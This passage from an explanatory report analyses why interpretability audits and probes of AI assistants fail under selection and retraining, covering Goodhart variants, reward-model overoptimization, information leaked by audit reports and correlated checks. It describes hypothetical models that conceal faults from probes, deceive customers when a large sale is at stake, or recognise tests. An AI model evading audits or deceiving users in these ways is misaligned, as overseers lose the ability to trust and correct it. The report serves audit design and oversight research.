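The remedy is to select less hard, or to revalidate the signal on models like those selection now produces. Discounting the score doesn't help, because the discount is based on the old range. It is also hard to know when to stop selecting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four courses that true quality can take as selection gets stronger, including one where it first falls and then recovers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into the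 reward, but that an agent with limited capabilities can still do better than the status quo.

Gui and colleagues are a little more hopeful. With correct labels for a pool of candidates, they can estimate where selection starts to do harm, and limits based on those estimates usually helped on held-out data. But they also prove that such a pool can't be used to certify selection from a larger number of candidates. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change the chance that the top-scoring assistant is safe by at most 5 percentage points when there are 50 to choose from, but by up to 86 points when there are 2,000. A supplier could therefore validate its audit on 50 assistants, find nothing wrong, and encounter the defect only when it searches over many more.

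### Causal Goodhart

So far the supplier has only chosen among models. Causal Goodhart arises when it changes a model to improve the signal, and the signal was never the thing that made models safe. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases by where the intervention happens. Two of the structures look like this, with $X$ as some third factor:

$$\text{honesty} \leftarrow X \rightarrow \text{signal} \qquad\qquad \text{honesty} \rightarrow X \rightarrow \text{signal}$$

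On the left, $X$ might be the instructions an assistant received in training. Instructions to sell by any means make assistants both dishonest and pushy, and a probe trained on such examples may detect pushiness. On the right, lying produces a side effect in the activations, which the probe detects. In both cases, the signal is informative about assistants that nobody has tampered with. If the supplier then fine-tunes the flagged assistant to speak in a calm, neutral tone, the score improves but the assistant still recommends the heater. In the simplest case, the supplier changes only the signal.

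The difference between choosing and changing is easy to state for the left-hand diagram. Let $V = X + e_1$ and $U = X + e_2$, where $X$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and all are normal. Then

$$E[V \mid U = 2] = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad E[V \mid \text{do}(U = 2)] = 0$$

where "do" means that someone sets $U$ to 2 without touching $X$. An assistant that happens to score 2 is probably safer than average. One that the supplier has pushed up to 2 is no safer than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

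One remedy is for the supplier to discard flagged assistants and draw new ones independently rather than retrain them, which avoids intervening on the signal. Another is to test beforehand whether the signal helps cause the behaviour, using the intervention test for probes described earlier. If the assistant still recommends the heater without the probe's direction, the probe was detecting a by-product, and training it away would probably achieve little. If the assistant now mentions the fires, the direction did influence the reply, and training that weakens it is more likely to change the behaviour too.

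Such a test applies only to the version of the model tested. Further training may build a second route to the same answer, so the auditor has to repeat the test on the retrained model. There is evidence that training can stop a signal from tracking what it used to measure. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), after 400 updates of training through a probe, the original probe tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones (AUROC 0.30), while newly fitted probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that the loss on a fixed probe can reach zero while the model continues to comply with harmful requests.

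### Adversarial Goodhart

In the last variant, another agent with its own goal causes the collapse. Suppose the agent has some influence over $N$ in $U = V + N$ and wants a high value of $W$, which is unrelated to $V$. It can arrange for $N to be large whenever $W$ is large. The supplier keeps models with a high $U$ and so unknowingly selects for $W$. For example, a sales assistant whose goal is revenue might be honest about cheap products, where lying gains little, and only suppress whatever the audit detects when a large sale is at stake.

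Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between agents that had their own goals from the start and agents that respond to an incentive the regulator created. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras to collect it. They add that an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms, for instance by steering the supplier towards a region where the signal is unreliable.

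Retraining a model to lower its deception score can conceal a fault without the model representing the audit at all, because retraining favours any change that lowers the score. The result looks the same as deliberate evasion on the audit used for retraining, so an unsafe model that passes is not necessarily an adversary.

Changing the audit should affect the two cases differently. A blindly optimised model has adapted to one signal, so a new signal with unrelated errors should detect it about as often as it detects unselected unsafe models. A model that reasons about auditors could anticipate the new signal, particularly if its training data described it, and could do so at the first audit, before any selection on that signal. Secrecy and held-out signals therefore work well against blind optimisation but less well against a capable adversary. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*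 (2025) defends against blind optimisation by training against one set of probes and checking with others.

Nobody has shown that deployed models deliberately disguise their activations to pass an audit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected no adversarial effects in its 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, but warned that its findings might not hold once models became capable enough. Current models often recognise tests, as Anthropic's figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests. To disguise its activations in an audit, a model would also need to be able to control them.

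### Which variant matters most for each signal

Probes are probably subject to causal Goodhart. A probe measures activations along one direction, and a small shift along that direction changes the score whether or not it changes anything else. The experiments on trained probes support this, at least for probes that stay fixed while the model trains.

Sparse dictionary features seem most exposed to the extremal form. Researchers fit the dictionary and its labels to one model. Retraining can move the activations to where the dictionary reconstructs them badly, and the absence of a "withholding information" feature is then very weak evidence that the model isn't withholding information. This claim rests mainly on reasoning, with some indirect support from the feature-atlas audit of the Lunaria Mousse model, which looked for the planted objectives in the part of the activations that a reference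 dictionary had failed to capture.

Circuits are tested by intervention, so the simple causal failure should affect them less than it affects an untested probe. Their weak point is probably that the tests cover a limited range of questions. A circuit that explains how the assistant answers questions about heaters may not be the one it uses for questions about car seats, and selection on heater questions would favour models where the two differ. This, too, is an argument rather than an empirical finding.

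A full mechanistic account would by definition leave no error for selection to exploit and no inputs of interest outside its range. The first three variants could arise only through mistakes in the account or a part the auditor wrongly believed negligible. An account that covers 99% of a network's behaviour would not give this protection, since selection would favour models whose faults lie in the remaining 1%, though no one can test this argument yet.

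## Selection pressure in bits and the bandwidth of an audit

A supplier who picks the best of fifty assistants selects harder than one who picks the better of two. A supplier who sees a score after every training run gets more information about the audit than one who learns only whether an assistant passed or failed. Both the selection and the information are measurable in bits, but the two counts often differ greatly and limit different kinds of failure.

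### Counting selection

Keeping a fraction $p$ of models is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of selection, so keeping half is one bit and keeping one in 1,024 is ten. An early post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts bits the same way, starting from the chance that a random choice would do equally well. An audit that 92% of the supplier's assistants pass applies only 0.12 bits.

This count is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. If the supplier keeps a fraction $p$ of the models, each surviving model becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the average is $\log_2(1/p)$.

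Best-of-n selection takes slightly more work. Let $u$ be the fraction of all models that score below a given one. The best of $n$ random models falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single random draw. The KL divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For $n = 16$ the result is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. It would be four bits if the supplier always got a model from the top sixteenth, but the best of sixteen falls outside the top sixteenth 36% of the time. Tied scores can only lower the result, so the formula gives an upper limit when the score is coarse.

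Weak selection can't do much harm by itself, because keeping a fraction $p$ of the models multiplies any group's share by at most $1/p$. The supplier's 20 undetected unsafe assistants were 2% of the original 1,000 and are 2.2% of the 920 that passed, the largest increase possible at that pass rate. Taking the best of 16 multiplies a group's share by at most 16, so a defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores does little harm in a small pool.

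### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes as this kind of selection increases. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studies reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

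With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning, which updates the language model itself to earn more reward. It doesn't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about the best of 12 and returns to its starting value at about the best of 1,400.

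"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" settled on its best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the paper warns against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Many changes to a model add to the divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. A supplier therefore can't assume that three bits of retraining are as safe as three bits of best-of-n selection.

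Later work extended these curves to training methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula describes these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve, so overoptimization evidently occurs even without an explicit reward model.

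The other extension concerns the amount of data behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the improvement in true quality satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence in nats, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the score and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly, since doubling the limit requires raising $M$ to roughly the fourth power. The limit levels off where the 2022 curves fell because it describes the best possible use of the labels, and a real reward model will usually do worse.

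Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak score depends on $M$, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. Their proof also assumes that comparing two answers provides no information about a third, so it is a poor model of a probe that generalises from its examples. The lesson for audits is probably only qualitative. If an auditor has validated a signal on only a handful of models known to be unsafe, the supplier shouldn't expect to gain much by searching through thousands of candidates.

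### What the reports reveal

Suppose the supplier retrains a flagged assistant and repeats the same audit up to twenty times, stopping at the first pass. The first pass can come in any of the twenty rounds or not at all, so the record has 21 possible forms and contains at most $\log_2 21$, or about 4.4 bits. If the supplier runs all twenty rounds regardless and is told "pass" or "fail" each time, the maximum is 20 bits. If each round instead reports a 16-bit score, the maximum is 320 bits.

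These are maximums, and the actual amount can be much smaller. If the supplier draws fresh assistants and 92% of them pass, the record contains about 0.44 bits on average, because it nearly always consists of a single pass.

No comparably useful limit applies to differentiating through the signal. The gradient of a linear probe's score with respect to the activations is a multiple of the probe's vector $w$, so a single gradient can reveal the probe's entire direction.

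Why does the number of bits matter? An audit normally uses a sample of prompts, and a model can do better on that sample than it would on all the prompts the auditor cares about. For a model that the supplier fixed in advance, such errors average out to zero. They don't if the supplier chose the model with the help of results on the same sample. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a limit on the resulting bias. Let $\phi_i$ be the score of model $i$ on the sample, $\mu_i$ its score over all prompts, and $T$ the model the supplier ends up with. Then

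$$\left|E[\phi_T - \mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the size of the sampling errors, whose tails must be no heavier than a normal distribution's. $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the sample scores. It is zero if the choice is independent of the scores and can't exceed the information in the reports the supplier received.

The proof is short. Let $P$ be the actual joint distribution of scores and choice, and $Q$ the distribution with the same scores and choices but no connection between them. The KL divergence from $Q$ to $P$ is $I$. A standard inequality states that for any function $f$,

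$$E_P[f] \le I + \ln E_Q\left[e^f\right]$$

Set $f = t(\phi_T - \mu_T)$ with $t > 0$. Under $Q$ the choice is independent of the errors, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives a bias of at most $I/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2I}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$. The same argument with $-f$ bounds the bias in the other direction. Aouad and colleagues use the same steps to obtain the $K$ part of their limit.

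If fifty models are equally safe and their scores differ only by independent errors, the choice of the best-scoring one carries $\ln 50$, or 3.9, nats of information about the errors. The bias in its score is at most $2.8\sigma$, and about $2.25\sigma$ if the errors are normal. Picking at random from the best $m_0$ of $m$ such models carries $\ln(m/m_0)$ nats, which equals the amount of selection. When the models differ in safety, the choice depends less on the errors, so it carries less information about them than the amount of selection.

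A limit on the average error still permits an occasional large one. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that mutual information can't provide high-probability guarantees. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) obtains them by counting the possible records instead. Each record leads the supplier to one model, and the chance of a large error is known for a model fixed in advance. Reports totaling $k$ bits allow at most $2^k$ records, so the chance grows by a factor of at most $2^k$.

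The table applies both limits to an imaginary audit that scores each of 1,000 prompts between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. The supplier knows nothing about the prompts except what it learns from the reports. Errors are in percentage points.

| Feedback over 20 rounds | Most bits | Limit on average error | Limit on the chance that the score flatters the model by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry until the first pass | 4.4 | 3.9 points | 1 in 23 million |
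| Pass or fail in every round | 20 | 8.3 points | 1 in 460 |
| A 16-bit score in every round | 320 | 33 points | None |

A useless limit is not evidence that the supplier has overfitted. It only means that the calculation can't rule this out.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Statisticians would normally use fresh data for every test, which may be impractical for an auditor with few good prompts. Dwork and colleagues designed a way to reuse a hidden test set, called a holdout, many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, also needs an open set that the analyst can study freely. In an audit it would work like this:

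1. The supplier submits a model, and the auditor computes its average score on the open prompts and on the hidden ones.
2. The auditor compares the difference between the averages with a tolerance, such as 0.04, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, the auditor returns the open average. The supplier could have computed that figure alone, so it learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
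4. If the difference is larger, the auditor returns the hidden average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the auditor stops answering.

The number of questions the auditor can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them use any of the budget. A simpler version, SparseValidate, returns only a yes or no and limits the number of failures. If 1,000 audits produce at most three failures, the record of all 1,000 answers contains at most about 27 bits.

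In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random attributes and labels independent of them. An analyst selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the open and the hidden data, then tested a classifier built from them on the same hidden data. With 500 attributes, the measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it gives evidence of how Thresholdout performs in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

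*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses a similar problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. If an entry beats the best so far by more than a step $\eta$, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, so the team learns nothing about small differences.

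The proof again counts records. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. To describe the whole record, it is enough to list when each improvement happened and the new score, which after $t$ entries takes at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta} \text{ bits}$$

With a step of 0.05, that is 234 bits for twenty entries and 358 for a thousand. Publishing a 16-bit score for every entry would allow 320 and 16,000 bits. The Ladder therefore has a small advantage with twenty entries and a large one with a thousand.

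Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score better than chance against the hidden answers, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance. With ordinary leaderboard scores, the apparent improvement after $k$ entries to a test with $n$ answers grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, but with the Ladder it remained small.

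On 1,785 entries from a real competition, however, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking, since the teams had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that this is because people who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. A developer who treats audit results this way may weaken the audit less than the worst case allows. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant uses several accounts, the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams retraining the same assistant and sharing their results would weaken the audit in a similar way.

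### Rewards computed from a sealed audit

In the methods so far, people read the results and decide what to do next. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, consider an agent that receives the results as reward. After each update, the reward is the decrease in the agent's loss on a fixed test that it can't inspect. If $L_t$ is the loss after update $t$, the total reward after $T$ updates is

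$$(L_0 - L_1) + (L_1 - L_2) + \dots + (L_{T-1} - L_T) = L_0 - L_T$$

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent can't earn reward indefinitely without improving. The terms cancel only if the agent loses reward when it gets worse. When Mittal and Gupta rewarded every improvement but ignored relapses, a model that alternated between two states collected a total reward of 1.42 while its loss got slightly worse. A supplier that credits its staff for every fall in the deception score, without deducting for later rises, would create the same loophole.

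A real test contains only $n$ items. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest sampling error for any model the agent could reach. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the first and last. Each can be wrong by at most $\Delta_n$, so the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most $2\Delta_n$. This bound grows with the variety of reachable models but not with the number of rounds. When Mittal and Gupta trained directly on a test of 24 items, the apparent improvement was 2.39, but the loss on fresh items rose by 1.50.

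They also built an attacker that saw only scores. After 8,000 queries to a 200-item test, the gap between apparent and true improvement reached 3.24, above the threshold of 1.64, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. The threshold matches the formula for 8,000 models fixed in advance, and the attacker could exceed it because it chose its models after seeing earlier scores. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the gap to 1.37. Using the Ladder, rounding scores, and releasing only one result each reduced it to zero. Without any of these defences, the attack always succeeded on tests of up to 800 items and never on tests of 3,200 or more.

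The "audit" in this work measures prediction error on grid puzzles, and Mittal and Gupta say that it doesn't certify safety. For an interpretability audit, $\Delta_n$ would have to cover every model that fine-tuning could produce, and nobody knows how to calculate a useful value for $\Delta_n$ in that case.

### How much control one bit buys

Audit reports also help a supplier repair models, and information theory limits this use as well. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that observes a system with one that acts blindly. They measure success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. Their result is

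$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the reduction with observation. The right side is the best reduction without observation plus the information that the controller $C$ obtains about the state $X$. Each bit of that information therefore adds at most one bit to the reduction.

Suppose a labelling mistake has reversed one setting in half of the supplier's assistants, and the supplier can either leave the setting alone or reverse it. If it treats every assistant the same way, half will still be wrong. With one bit of information about each assistant, it can reverse the wrong settings and leave the rest alone. The entropy of the setting then falls from one bit to zero, which is the most the formula allows. If the supplier could instead overwrite the setting with the correct value, it could fix every assistant without inspecting any.

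Fine-tuning on honest product warnings is closer to overwriting, so a supplier may be able to repair a lot with very little information from the audit. But some faults, such as a few mistranslated documents in a huge training set, are hard to correct without knowing where they are.

The result has limits. A group of assistants that all lie about heaters has no entropy in that respect, so low entropy does not imply safety. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the blind term as the best reduction from any starting distribution, which may be larger than the reduction available from the actual one. The supplier also cannot simply add up twenty rounds. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the multi-step version is very weak and may fail for some strategies, because it ignores what the controller remembers from earlier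 observations.

### Errors that the limits don't cover

An audit score can differ from a model's actual safety for two reasons:

$$\text{score} - \text{safety} = (\text{sample score} - \text{full score}) + (\text{full score} - \text{safety})$$

The full score is the score the model would get if the auditor could use every relevant prompt. The limits from Russo and Zou, Thresholdout and the Ladder apply only to the first bracket. A blind spot belongs to the second bracket, because an auditor with unlimited prompts and a completely secret test would still pass every model in the blind spot.

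A supplier can end up with unsafe assistants that pass the audit without learning anything about the audit. In the supplier's first batch of 1,000 assistants, 20 were unsafe and passed before the supplier had seen any results. The first round of retraining then concealed the fault in 8 of the 80 flagged assistants. Retraining the same assistants without an audit might have had the same effect, because the concealment came from the way fine-tuning changes activations. Low bandwidth wouldn't have prevented the 20 unsafe passes or the 8 concealed faults.

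Limiting what the auditor reports helps if evasion depends on a secret. Suppose the auditor picks one probe at random from a large collection, and any model fixed in advance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of evading it. If the audit allows up to 20 attempts and stops at the first pass, it can produce 21 different records, so the chance of evasion rises to at most 21 in a million. If it instead reports 20 separate pass-or-fail results, it can produce about a million records, and the upper limit rises to about 100%. If a model fixed in advance already has a 2% chance of evading the probe, even 21 records allow a chance of up to 42%. The true figure could be much lower, but counting bits no longer provides much reassurance. An auditor therefore needs to know how likely a model fixed in advance is to evade the probe, as well as how much the reports reveal, and only tests on unsafe models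 can help estimate that likelihood.

### Why bandwidth cuts both ways

A richer signal is harder to satisfy by accident. A probe outputs one number, perhaps 16 bits. If a sparse dictionary has a million features and 50 are active on a token, listing the active ones takes about 780 bits, not counting their strengths. A model that has to look normal across all these features has less freedom than one that only has to keep a single number low. If many features change together, the 780 bits provide fewer than 780 independent checks, and the difference in freedom is smaller than the bit counts imply.

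Richer reports also make faults easier to repair. If any of 1,000 datasets could be the cause of a fault, finding it from pass-or-fail results takes at least ten rounds, even if each round rules out half the remaining datasets. A report that names the dataset identifies it in one round. The text readouts that helped explain Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies gave researchers a lead of this kind, which a single failing grade would not have provided.

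The same detail can help a supplier hide a fault. A report that the "withholding information" feature was active on the heater reply shows the supplier which feature the auditor checks, and on which kind of prompt. The supplier could use this to find the training examples that taught the assistant to withhold information, or to fine-tune the model until the feature stays inactive. More detail may therefore raise both the repair rate and the concealment rate. Suppose that with a pass-or-fail audit the repair rate is 0.3 and the concealment rate is 0.1, so that 75% of flagged models end up safe. If a detailed report doubles the repair rate and triples the concealment rate, the work goes faster, but only 67% end up safe. If it doubles the repair rate and leaves the concealment rate unchanged, 86% do. Nobody has measured which case is more typical.

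Only information that affects the supplier's choices counts towards the leak, so the auditor could inspect thousands of features and return a single bit. The supplier would then lack the detail it needs to repair the model. A compromise would be to release one full report, stop using that audit as evidence, and test the repaired model with an audit that the supplier hasn't seen and that has a different blind spot.

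The bits an audit reveals are hard to count when auditors and trainers work for the same company. They may discuss results informally, reuse each other's prompts or publish the method, and the next model may be trained on that publication. A formal record of twenty passes and failures would then greatly understate what the trainers know.

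## How many independent checks an audit contains

An audit can report hundreds of bits and still give only one or two separate reasons to think a model is safe. Suppose the supplier runs three checks on every assistant and keeps only the assistants that pass all three. Each check misses 20% of unsafe assistants. If the misses are independent, an unsafe assistant passes all three with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Assuming again that every safe assistant passes, the likelihood ratio is 125 and the evidential weight is about 7 bits, three times that of one check.

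Defence in depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect safeguards, relies on the fact that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the techniques always fail in the same cases.

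### Common causes

Reliability engineers handle the cases in between by attributing a fraction of each component's failures to a common cause that disables all the components at once. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call this "beta-factor" model the de facto standard, since the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems.

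Suppose a tenth of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all the checks share. Then 2% of unsafe assistants pass every check. To miss 20% overall, a check must also miss 18 percentage points' worth of the remaining 98%, which is a miss rate of 0.18 / 0.98, or 18.4%, among those assistants. If these other misses are independent, the chance that an unsafe assistant passes $n$ checks is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.184^n$$

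For three checks this is 2.6%, more than three times the figure from simple multiplication. Adding checks shrinks the second term, but the first stays at 2%. A safe assistant passes with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 / 0.02 = 50.

| Checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with the common cause | Likelihood ratio with the common cause | Share of unsafe models passing all earlier checks that the last one also misses |
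|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 19 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 38 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 47 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 49 | 96% |

To find how many independent checks an audit is equivalent to, divide the evidential weight of the whole audit by the weight of one check. By this measure, the three checks in this example are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and adding more such checks can't raise that number above $\log 50 / \log 5$, or about 2.4. The correlation between any two checks' misses is only 0.08, so a common cause of misses can be easy to overlook and still severely limit the audit's evidential weight.

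False alarms further reduce the value of adding checks. If each check independently flags 10% of safe assistants, the likelihood ratio for passing all of them peaks at 31 with four checks and falls to 17 with ten, because most of the assistants the extra checks reject are safe.

Checks can also miss the same models without sharing a flaw. Suppose half of all unsafe models have an obvious fault, which each check misses 5% of the time, and half have a subtle one, which each check misses 35% of the time. The average miss rate is still 20%, but three checks jointly miss 2.2%, even if their misses are independent within each group. The joint miss rate has no floor in this case, and each further check cuts it by nearly two thirds. An auditor who finds too many joint misses would therefore want to know whether they come from subtle faults or a shared blind spot, because more checks of the same kind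 would help only with subtle faults.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the independence assumption decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Engineers predicted the system's reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates. This method works for hardware because physical wear can be independent from one copy to the next, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes, but design faults need not be independent across versions.

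In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

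Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, and in two of those, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases with two or more failures.

The published counts also show that redundancy helped a lot, though far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A program picked at random failed on about 700 cases in a million. Both programs in a random pair failed on 13, and all three in a random trio failed on 1.1. Under independence, those last two figures would have been 0.36 and less than 0.001. Adding a second program made it about 54 times rarer for every program to fail on the same case, and adding a third made it another 12 times rarer.

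About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so working in separate locations did not prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones. They caution that the result comes from one small application and doesn't show that N-version programming is useless.

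### Ensembles of reward models

The same question came up in AI when researchers tried to prevent over-optimisation by using several reward models instead of one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and used a larger model as the gold standard. It combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the best of up to 12,500 answers was selected, the lowest score and the penalised average showed no over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. The plain average did lead to over-optimisation when those labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised average also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent over-optimisation.

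Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. In one test on summaries, those chosen by five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five from the same pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

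But all the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries also doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues think that training leads to answers unlike those in the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Coste and colleagues got better results, but they used synthetic preference labels rather than human ones.

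*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output heads did about as well as three separate reward models. The single network saves computing power, but the result may also mean that using separate models had added little independence.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limits of such ensembles by splitting each evaluator's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$. For $J$ evaluators, the variance of the average error is

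$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Averaging evaluators' scores reduces only the part of the error that is individual to each evaluator. Suppose each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.3. If the supplier picks the best of fifty equally safe assistants using one evaluator, luck adds about 2.25 to the winner's score. With five evaluators it adds about 1.5, and with a hundred it still adds about 1.25. If the hundred evaluators' errors were independent, it would add only about 0.2.

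Evaluators' scores differ only because of errors they don't share, so evaluators can all agree and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. The scores would be the same if every model were slightly less safe than assumed and every evaluator overrated safety by that amount. An auditor therefore needs some evidence besides the scores of which models are safe.

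Recent studies of language models as judges suggest how large the shared part can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The standard formula for the effective number of votes gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

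All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using judges from different developers reduces the correlation but doesn't make their errors independent.

Even all the pairwise correlations between checks don't determine how often the checks all fail together, so an auditor who needs that rate has to count the unsafe models that every check misses. Three checks that each miss 20% of unsafe models, and are uncorrelated in pairs, can jointly miss anything from 0% to 4%. Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and gives an example. Sixty-seven models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical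 model that used all the pairwise correlations.

### Which interpretability checks are separate

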